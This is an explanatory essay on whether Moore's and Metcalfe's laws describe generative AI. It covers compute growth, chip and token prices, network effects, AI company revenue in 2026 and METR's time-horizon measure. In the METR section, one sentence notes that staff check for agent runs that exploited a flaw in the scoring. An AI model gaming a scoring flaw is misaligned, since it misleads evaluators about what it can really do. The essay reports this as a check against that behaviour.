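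They used a second model to estimate when a bubble would burst. It assumes that the price follows a hyperbolic curve with oscillations that get faster, and that the bubble must burst before the curve reaches infinity. Fitted to the first 95% of four past bubbles, it gave dates close to the actual peaks. That isn't much warning, since the last 5% of the 98-day bubble of early 2013 was about five days. The researchers also could choose that cut-off only because they already knew when the peak was.

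Longer forecasts required predicting user growth, which again raised the problem of estimating an S-curve's ceiling. One fit to the user data gave a ceiling of 28 million active addresses, while another that included about 14 more months of early data gave 939 billion. Wheatley and colleagues called long-term predictions from such curves "effectively meaningless".

Their forecast for the start of 2023 illustrates why. The lower of the two curves predicted 2.6 million active addresses, which their best-fitting formula converts into a market value of about $310 billion. The actual value was about $320 billion, but the match was a coincidence, because only about a million addresses were active. For that number, the formula gives roughly $60 billion.

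The price had gone far above and below the forecast path. Bitcoin reached almost $69,000 in November 2021 and fell to about $16,000 a year later, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency TerraUSD and the exchange FTX. In December 2024 it passed $100,000, although the number of active addresses was about the same as in 2018. Addresses may have become a worse measure of users, since an exchange can hold coins for many customers at one address. If so, a formula based on addresses is also less useful.

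Forecasts of cryptocurrency adoption were also too high. In January 2022 the exchange Crypto.com estimated that 295 million people owned cryptocurrency and projected a billion owners by the end of the year if growth continued at a similar rate. Its estimate for that December was 425 million. Metcalfe's law still has defenders in the industry. Fidelity Digital Assets, which sells cryptocurrency services to investors, calls it one of the most compelling ways to value bitcoin.

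### Was "internet time" real?

During the dot-com boom, people spoke of "internet time", in which everything happened faster than in the rest of the economy. Karpf (2023), in *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law*, argues that this belief persisted after the facts stopped supporting it. He distinguishes Moore's law as a target for chipmakers from the much broader faith that technology in general keeps accelerating. He considers that faith political because it implies that governments are too slow to regulate technology and shouldn't try.

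Karpf once shared the belief, and he thinks it was reasonable in the 1990s. The internet of 1998 looked little like that of 1993. But when he read every back issue of Wired in 2018, he realised the internet had hardly changed since 2013. In 2023 mostly the same large companies still offered the same services, although promoters had announced one new era after another, including 3D printing, Google Glass, cryptocurrency and the metaverse.

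Consumer products followed a similar pattern. The desktop computer Karpf took to college in 1997 could barely run the version of Windows released four years later. Karpf recalls in *Bullet Points* that a laptop he bought in 2012 still worked in 2021, apart from the "e" key.

As early as 2000, Odlyzko found that internet time was mostly a myth. Apart from the web and browsers, new internet products and services still took about a decade to become widespread. Odlyzko and Karpf differ on the 1990s, but Odlyzko was describing how quickly people adopted new products, and Karpf was describing how quickly the products changed.

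As another commenter on his essay complained, Karpf doesn't define a rate of innovation, so his evidence shows that consumer technology changed less visibly after about 2013, not that progress slowed everywhere. He conceded that generative AI seemed more solid than Web3 and might be an exception. In *Bullet Points* (2024), he was more sceptical and agreed with critics who said AI's promoters had the timing wrong. AI systems have improved greatly since then.

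### What the laws could predict

Some forecasts with specific dates were accurate. The Commerce Department report that spread the 100-day claim also projected that personal computers would perform 100 billion instructions per second by 2012, about 250 times as many as in 1998. This required a doubling every 21 months, and the fastest desktop processors of 2012 reached about that level. The report applied Moore's law to chips, where it had a long record. The error was in extending similar growth rates to internet traffic, which depends on what people want to do online.

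To derive a price from Metcalfe's law, an investor has to predict how many users there will be, which network they will choose, what each connection is worth and how much of that value the network's owners can keep. Because the law squares the number of users, a user forecast that is 2.6 times too high, like the one for bitcoin, produces a value 6.8 times too high. The law describes a real mechanism, in which users attract more users, but the dates, winners and prices that investors drew from it depended on those predictions.

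## Do the chips, computing power and prices behind generative AI follow Moore's law?

Forecasters went wrong in the dot-com boom by applying the growth rate of one part of the industry to another. The same mistake is easy to make with generative AI, because some of its inputs are growing much faster than chips are improving.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks those inputs. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable ones at a given date, has grown fivefold every year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. At the central rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, compared with every two years under Moore's law. The leading models now use about 10,000 times as much as in 2020, an increase that would have taken almost 27 years at Moore's pace. The latest part of the trend is the least certain because there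 is little data on closed models after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Faster chips, more chips and longer training

Ignoring idle time, training compute equals the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the length of training. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each factor from 2018 onwards. The last column shows the yearly rates compounded over eight years.

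| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 16× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 67× |
| Length of training | 1.53× | 30× |
| All three multiplied | 3.65× | 31,000× |

Epoch AI's direct estimate for total training compute was higher, at 4.17× a year. The estimates differ because developers disclose different details about different models, so each row uses a different sample. Among models with all three figures, their product grew 4.27× a year.

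The growth in chip speed happens to equal a doubling every two years. If developers had kept the number of chips and the length of training fixed, training compute would have grown 16-fold in eight years. At the measured rate of 4.17× a year, it would have grown about 91,000-fold over the same period.

Cost estimates also suggest that most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar rises by 49%. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of 5.2× a year, close to the observed fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. By 2025 the largest systems had more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized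 city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

Longer training runs will probably stop contributing to growth first. If a run lasts too long, a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months, which frontier models would reach around 2027 on current trends. Without longer runs, growth would fall to 2.4× a year at the rates in the table, unless developers bought chips faster.

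### Huang's law

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, which are descended from graphics processors (GPUs). Huang's law, named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that the performance of these chips more than doubles every two years. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, put the gain over the previous decade at 1,000-fold for running AI models, which means doubling every year. He divided it up as follows:

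| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer bits | 16 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Finer manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 |
| Skipping some multiplications by zero | 2 |

Transistors therefore contributed a factor of 2.5 to the 1,000-fold improvement, although the other improvements also needed transistors. The complex instructions save energy because a chip uses energy to fetch and interpret every instruction. If one instruction multiplies two small grids of numbers, the chip does this once instead of dozens of times.

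Lower precision works because AI models tolerate rounding. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). But common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room for further cuts. Two more halvings would reduce a four-bit number to a single bit, which can take only two values.

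Dally's figures describe Nvidia's own products under favourable conditions. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman held precision at 16 bits and found that performance grew 36% a year, slightly slower than Moore's law.

Speed per chip also doesn't account for cost. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300 with its P100 of 2016. The newer chip delivers about 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Moore's law would give a factor of 23 over nine years.

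The 49% annual gain in performance per dollar comes from the same analysis, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The analysis multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling the speed by halving the bits counts as no progress. The gains were uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Since the early 2010s, Epoch AI finds, it has doubled about every 2.5 years. Moore's two-year doubling falls between these two rates. Since the cost per transistor has been flat for more than a decade, most of the improvement must come from how designers use the transistors.

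Nvidia also sells racks that connect 72 chips so that they can work on one model. A bigger system can do more, but the buyer pays for every chip in it. Some of the gain comes from better memory and connections, which keep chips from sitting idle while data arrives. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

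### What more compute buys

Researchers describe the benefit of extra compute with scaling laws. A language model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts text. If developers balance the size of the model against the amount of training text, loss falls with training compute, C, roughly as

L = E + kC^(−a)

E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because people's next words are never fully predictable. More training can still reduce the rest. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted separate terms for model size and data, and its results imply that a is about 0.15.

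With that exponent, multiplying compute by 10 always multiplies the remaining error by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71:

| Training compute | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes about 100 times as much compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, developers reach that amount in just under three years. At the pace of Moore's law, they would need more than 13. The remaining error falls by 21% a year at the faster pace and by 5% a year at the slower one.

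Steady improvement in prediction therefore requires exponentially growing compute, and most of that growth has come from larger budgets. The formula describes text prediction, but a given fall in loss may bring a large or small gain in what a model can do.

### Doing more with the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better model designs, training methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. If a new model predicts text as well as last year's with a third of the training compute, efficiency has tripled. To estimate the trend, researchers fit a scaling law to models from many years and let the compute required fall with time. A team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that the compute required halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8× gain in efficiency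 a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the efficiency of running models instead of training them. They started from what it cost to run each model on a benchmark and fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for models that perform equally well. Gundlach and colleagues then restricted the data to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reasoning that competition keeps their prices close to cost. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated algorithmic progress at about 3× a year. The estimate covers whatever gain remains, so it would also include any effect of thinner profit margins or of training models to do well on the benchmark.

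The two figures agree, which is reassuring, but they measure different things. If the training estimate still holds, fivefold growth in compute has the effect of about 14-fold growth.

### The price of a fixed capability

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4, which cost 12 cents per million tokens, could beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions.

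Epoch AI measured such declines on six benchmarks. It found the cheapest model that reached a given score at each date, then fitted an exponential trend to the prices. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and scores, the annual rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines all began after January 2024, and a trend could rest on as few as four prices. The data end in early 2025, so they can't show whether those rates lasted.

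Gundlach and colleagues found a much slower decline, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year, from April 2024 to late 2025. They calculated the cost of running the whole benchmark, which matters because reasoning models, trained to work through intermediate steps, use far more tokens per answer. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models. The rate still varied widely with performance, from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group of models to 31-fold for the strongest.

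*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) grouped models by market tier. Prices in the cheapest tier halved every 1.1 years, but flagship prices followed no clear trend.

| Measure | Yearly fall in price | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1.4× | 24 months |
| Cheapest tier (Du) | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Fixed performance (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5–10× | 4–5 months |
| Fixed performance, median (Epoch AI) | 50× | 2 months |

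Even by the slower estimates, the price of last year's capability is falling far faster than the pace of Moore's law. Gundlach and colleagues' range is probably the better guide for budgeting, because it covers later models and includes every token the buyer pays for.

### Why bills rise anyway

Few heavy users are content with last year's capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because newer models were larger and produced longer reasoning. A single run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, could cost thousands of dollars. In Du's data, reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models.

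Developers can partly replace training with longer reasoning, but MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much compute each time someone uses the model. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of this extra compute will be a lasting burden, because a developer pays for training once but for reasoning with every use. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, since the cost of reaching any given capability falls so quickly.

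Spending by the heaviest users has risen sharply. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

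These bills also pay for more work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the cost of AI relative to paying a person for the same task had not risen from one frontier model to the next, even though the tasks had become longer.

In John Quiggin's terms, demand for AI looks elastic, since total spending rises as the price falls. But the product is also improving, so some of the extra spending is for things no one could buy before.

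### Chips and memory in 2026

The price of computing power rose in 2026. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but then rose 30% in four months. The Technology Express reported in *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. List prices were still rising in October, when IntuitionLabs found that Amazon had raised one of its H100 rates by 15% since August.

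Memory is in short supply partly because of how language models generate text. For every new token, the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In an example from Epoch AI, a model has a trillion weights of half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes in total. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can read 576,000 gigabytes a second, so it reads all the weights in about 0.87 milliseconds. Each read can serve hundreds of users at once, but the rack must also read each user's stored context, which grows with the length of the conversation or task. Agents that work through large amounts of code therefore need a lot of fast memory.

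Three companies make most of this memory, and they also supply makers of phones, cars and game consoles. A chart by the software engineer Alderson shows the price of one type of ordinary computer memory rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. DRAM prices had already flattened instead of falling in line with Moore's law, and the AI boom then made them rise steeply.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because it relies on totals that combine small and large models. Rising rents for a four-year-old chip are stronger evidence of a shortage.

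### Railways, fibre and data centres

Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is almost 1% of world output and equivalent to 3% of American GDP, though some of the spending takes place outside the United States, so its share of the American economy is below 3%. That share is probably still larger than in the telecoms boom, when American investment reached a little over 1% of GDP in 2000. It is much smaller than in Britain's railway boom, when building lines took about 7% of national income at the 1847 peak. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment supplied almost 40% of American growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

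AI companies are renting all the chips they can get, whereas telecoms companies laid fibre far ahead of demand and left most of it unused. But fibre and railway lines last for decades, while Epoch AI found that developers stop training frontier models on a leading chip about four years after its release. Older chips remain useful for other work, as the rising rent for H100s shows, but a collapse in demand would leave behind less of lasting value than the fibre glut did.

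### Power, factories and money

Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, roughly as fast as they become more cost-effective. A dollar's worth of chips therefore draws about as much power as before, so power use rises in step with spending. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, a record of one gigawatt would rise to 28 gigawatts in four more years, about as much as all the world's AI data centres could draw in late 2025.

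Chip supply depends on a few companies that must expand together. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, but customers still wanted more. Epoch AI judged in a study for Google DeepMind that developers could probably overcome the limits on chips, power and data until 2030, according to its 2025 impact report (Epoch AI, 2026).

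Capital looks like the harder limit. The largest cloud companies increase their investment by about 70% a year. Combined with the 49% gain in performance per dollar, this lets them buy about 2.5 times as much computing power each year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the computing power of new chips sold each quarter. Leading developers have increased their compute faster by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years.

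After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did the same. With chips improving by 49% a year, investment would have to grow 2.7-fold each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $50 trillion in 2031 and exceed today's world output in 2032. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Freezing budgets would slow progress but not stop it. Chip performance per dollar, the part that most resembles Moore's law, might still rise by 49% a year. If algorithmic efficiency also kept growing 2.8-fold a year, the combined effect would be equivalent to compute growing about 4.2-fold a year, compared with 14-fold now. Under the scaling law above, the remaining error would then fall by about 19% a year instead of 33%. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and a frozen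 budget would limit how fast their experiments could grow.

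## Does Metcalfe's law apply to generative AI?

In his column for Government Technology, Paul Taylor wrote that "by extension of Metcalfe's law, more user interactions contribute to AI's knowledge". That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the law, which is based on the number of pairs of connected users. Chatbot users normally connect only to the model, not to each other, so a million users have a million connections.

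Sarnoff's law for broadcasters, under which value is proportional to the audience, is therefore a better starting point. Value can still grow faster than the audience if each user benefits more as others join. If v(n) is what the service is worth to a typical user when there are n users, its total value is

V = n × v(n)

Metcalfe's law requires v(n) to double whenever n doubles, but v(n) can fall as n grows. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that one model can serve many people at little extra cost only until computing capacity is congested. When chips are scarce, as in 2026, new users can slow answers or tighten limits for everyone else.

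### Learning from users

The usual reason to expect v(n) to rise is a feedback loop in which users supply data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Economists call this data-enabled learning. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms that compete for the same customers period after period. A firm's product is worth

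s + f(min(N, M))

to each customer, where s is its value without any learning, N is the number of customers the firm has served so far, and f is the value that learning adds. M is a threshold beyond which more data no longer help.

N includes customers who have since left. A firm that loses users therefore keeps what it learned from them, whereas a telephone network becomes less useful to its remaining users when others leave.

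The threshold matters more for growth. Suppose that a service is worth $10 a month to each user, and that learning adds $1 for every million users up to 20 million. (For simplicity, this example counts only current users.)

| Users | Value per user | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $20 | $200 million |
| 20 million | $30 | $600 million |
| 40 million | $30 | $1.2 billion |
| 80 million | $30 | $2.4 billion |

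Total value includes a squared term below the threshold, as in Metcalfe's law, so the first doubling of users triples it, but above the threshold value is proportional to the number of users.

ChatGPT's value can keep growing faster than its user base only if the model still learns something useful from its billionth user. Hagiu and Wright cite evidence that search engines improve with more data on past searches. The evidence for language models is indirect, and most of it suggests a weak effect. If more users reliably produced a better model, OpenAI should have pulled away from its rivals. But TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that no paid model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has stayed on top for long, and cites Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months.

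Who the users are may also matter. Taylor worried that models learn nothing from people who don't use them, and a million programmers may teach a coding model more than a hundred million casual users would. The economists Hagiu and Wright concluded in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers".

### Memory and personalisation

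A chatbot can also learn about one person by remembering past conversations and preferences, which makes it more useful to that person but not to anyone else. In Hagiu and Wright's model, such learning creates a switching cost but no network effect. A customer who leaves has to start again with a rival. This kind of learning also earns the winning firm less than learning from all users would. Customers know that they may become dependent on the firm and would benefit from a strong rival later, so the firm has to offer them a better price now.

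The best theoretical case for network effects in chatbots combines the two kinds of learning. Suppose two assistants are free and equally good today, but a new user expects most people to choose the first. Their data will make it better next year. By then, a user who chose the second would have to give up what it had learned about them to switch, so it makes sense to join the majority now. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this effect, even though trying a rival costs nothing.

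ChatGPT has both memory and the most users, so the argument fits it well. But the argument still depends on the extra data continuing to improve the model. In a later article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judged that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

### Tools, standards and shared content

A popular model might attract developers, whose tools then attract more users. This would make value grow faster than the number of users only if new tools kept adding value and worked better with that model than with its rivals.

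PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code, a programming tool based on Anthropic's Claude models, so deeply into their software development and compliance procedures that they wouldn't switch to a better rival model. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that among customers who bring Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, the share using both its developer platform and one of its own applications rose from about 30% in late 2025 to over 50% in the third quarter of 2026. Customers who use both would probably find it harder to leave. But one bank's use of Claude Code doesn't make the tool more valuable to another bank.

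Common standards spread the benefits of new tools across the industry. Connecting 5 models to 1,000 tools one by one takes 5,000 connectors, while a shared standard needs only 1,005. Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it, so a tool that follows it can make all three companies' models more useful.

Companies that resell models can also capture the network effect. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes a three-layer market in which developers license models to platforms and users choose among the platforms. Jacobs (2025) reports in *OpenAI's hype vs Anthropic's strategy* that Microsoft decided in 2025 to offer Claude alongside OpenAI's models in Copilot. If people choose Copilot because their colleagues use it, Microsoft benefits whichever model it runs on.

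Anthropic expects Claude to spread between colleagues. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, which says individual users "seed adoption" by teams and then whole organisations. Slack and Zoom described similar strategies, but their products connect colleagues, so each new user adds value for the others. People can recommend Claude to their colleagues without making it more valuable to those who already use it.

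Shared content could create another feedback loop if publishers wanted to supply the platform with the largest audience. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models a firm that chooses how much of its content to share with an AI platform, which then decides how much more to buy from outside experts. In some cases, the firm would pay the platform to take its data. The result is theoretical, and such sharing would favour the largest platform only if its rivals couldn't get the same content.

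### Agents that deal with one another

The number of possible pairs becomes relevant again if users have AI agents that negotiate or trade with each other. A market with b buyers' agents and s sellers' agents has b × s possible connections, so doubling both groups quadruples the number. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly's objection would still apply, since most of those connections would be worth very little.

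OpenAI's dots, introduced in September 2026, are an early version of such agents. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), each dot runs continuously, browses websites on its own cloud computer and can pay through a service built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. The user must confirm every payment. OpenAI plans to give each dot an email address.

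So far, dots mostly use networks that people already had, such as the web, email and payment cards. A dot that orders groceries is just as useful if nobody else has one. The value of agents would grow faster than their number only if they could do things together that they couldn't do through those existing networks. For OpenAI to keep the gain, its agents would also have to work better with each other than with other companies' agents. OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan only in December 2026, so it is too early to know whether either will happen.

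### Users and revenue in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar models but have very different numbers of users, which allows a rough test of the square law. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 1.11 billion monthly users in May 2026 and Claude had 245 million, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Anthropic's was $16.96 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Anthropic's revenue was therefore about 70% higher than OpenAI's, although Claude had less than a quarter as many users as ChatGPT.

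The table shows the predicted ratio of OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's under each rule. It uses Sensor Tower's user figures for December 2025 and May 2026. The actual figure for 2025 comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

| Rule | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 17 | 4.5 |
| n log n | 20 | 4.9 |
| n² | 304 | 21 |
| Actual | almost 3 | 0.6 |

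Accounting explains some of the gap. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of AI through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts only its share, about 20 cents, as revenue, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar, Semafor reports. If OpenAI counted these sales as Anthropic does, its annualised revenue for September would rise from about $50 billion to almost $70 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The same adjustment would raise its third-quarter revenue to about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

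Counting only paying customers doesn't make the law fit either. ChatGPT has more than 100 million, while Anthropic has disclosed about 40 million customers in total, according to Mediasat. Any rule under which more users bring more revenue would put OpenAI ahead in revenue, whatever the exponent.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from different kinds of users. Only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to Sky News Arabia's *خسائر فادحة تحاصر*. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). As with Facebook, revenue leaves out the value people get for free. The comparison therefore shows that user numbers are a poor guide to an AI company's revenue, but it can't rule out network effects.

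OpenAI's own growth looks much more like Metcalfe's law. Its weekly users rose about 1.5-fold, from 800 million in late 2025 to 1.2 billion in December 2026. If revenue grew with the square of users, it would have risen about 2.25-fold. It rose 2.6-fold, from $3.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

But OpenAI's mix of customers changed. Jacobs reported in 2025 that businesses supplied about 30% of its revenue, and *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that they supplied most of it by November 2026. Given the quarterly figures, those shares imply that business revenue more than quadrupled while other revenue grew less than 1.9-fold. Much of the apparent square law therefore comes from selling more to businesses.

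The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's existing customers, as a group, also spent about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, even after accounting for those who left. A network effect could have contributed, but better models and more uses for them would also raise spending.

Anthropic's quarterly growth then slowed from more than 140% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' models. If he is right, revenue depended more on the quality of the models than on how many people already used them.

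### Switching between models

ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026, by Sensor Tower's estimates, although strong network effects should draw users to the largest service. Google's Gemini gained partly because Google built it into Android phones, according to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* (2026).

People can also use several assistants. Americans who installed the Claude app in early 2026 spent only 5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month, according to Sensor Tower data in *Най-бързо в историята* (2026). People can try another chatbot without persuading their friends to move, which they might have to do with a messaging service.

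Users show some signs of growing loyalty. The share of new users of Claude's website who were still using it after six months rose from 25% to 45% (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). Memory could explain this, but so could better models. In July and August, Claude's American subscribers cancelled more often, while ChatGPT regained momentum with new products (NDTV Profit, 2026, *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger*).

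How hard it is for a business to switch AI suppliers depends partly on preparation. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a survey of 500 American executives, which found that 47% of companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when the authorities ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models and the company had to switch them off for everyone. Jan Karstens, technology chief at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while the others had to scramble.

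Data from Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, measure switching more directly. TechCentral.ie reports that open-weight models processed 13% of the platform's text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the spending. Developers evidently moved a lot of work to cheaper models within four months, but kept paying a premium for Claude on some tasks. Anthropic has to keep earning that premium with new models, since more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

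## Are AI capabilities growing linearly, exponentially or faster?

Anthropic and its rivals can charge a premium for new models because these can do things older ones can't. The pace of improvement in capabilities is harder to establish than the pace at which compute grows or prices fall. A single benchmark is of limited use, because models soon score close to 100% on it and their scores on the next benchmark aren't comparable with those on the first.

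Researchers have built two scales that cover longer periods: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the more famous METR time horizon. The Indian Express compares the time horizon to Moore's law and suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that METR's chart is holding up the global stock market. AI capabilities grow exponentially on METR's scale, but the best models have advanced linearly on the ECI since September 2024.

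### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete them as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. When it has no reliable timings, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

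METR then has an AI agent, which is a model combined with software that lets it use tools, attempt each task six times. Staff check the results for runs that exploited a flaw in the scoring. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. If t is the time a task takes people and h is the time horizon, the probability of success is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, P is 50%, whatever the value of β. If h is one hour and β is 1, the agent should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

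The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

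### The doubling time has shortened

METR's Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). No existing benchmark was both easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, so they combined three. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest tasks were single steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest could take an expert eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of almost an hour. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

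METR found that an exponential fitted these data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A straight line fits GPT-4 poorly, for example. A line from two seconds in late 2019 to one hour in February 2025 would put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 38 minutes. An exponential through the same two points gives about 4 minutes, which is close to METR's estimate. METR also rejects an S-curve, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and early data can't determine a ceiling.

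In early 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models and kept the old figures for the earliest ones. The table gives the doubling time in days.

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, whereas a single exponential would give about the same doubling time in every row. Growth since 2019 has therefore been faster than exponential. METR's comparison with a hyperbola used only models released up to March 2025, so it doesn't show what has happened since.

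The change between the columns shows how much the result depends on the tasks. With the new set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising them for later ones makes the trend steeper, even though the models hadn't changed.

### A test of extrapolation

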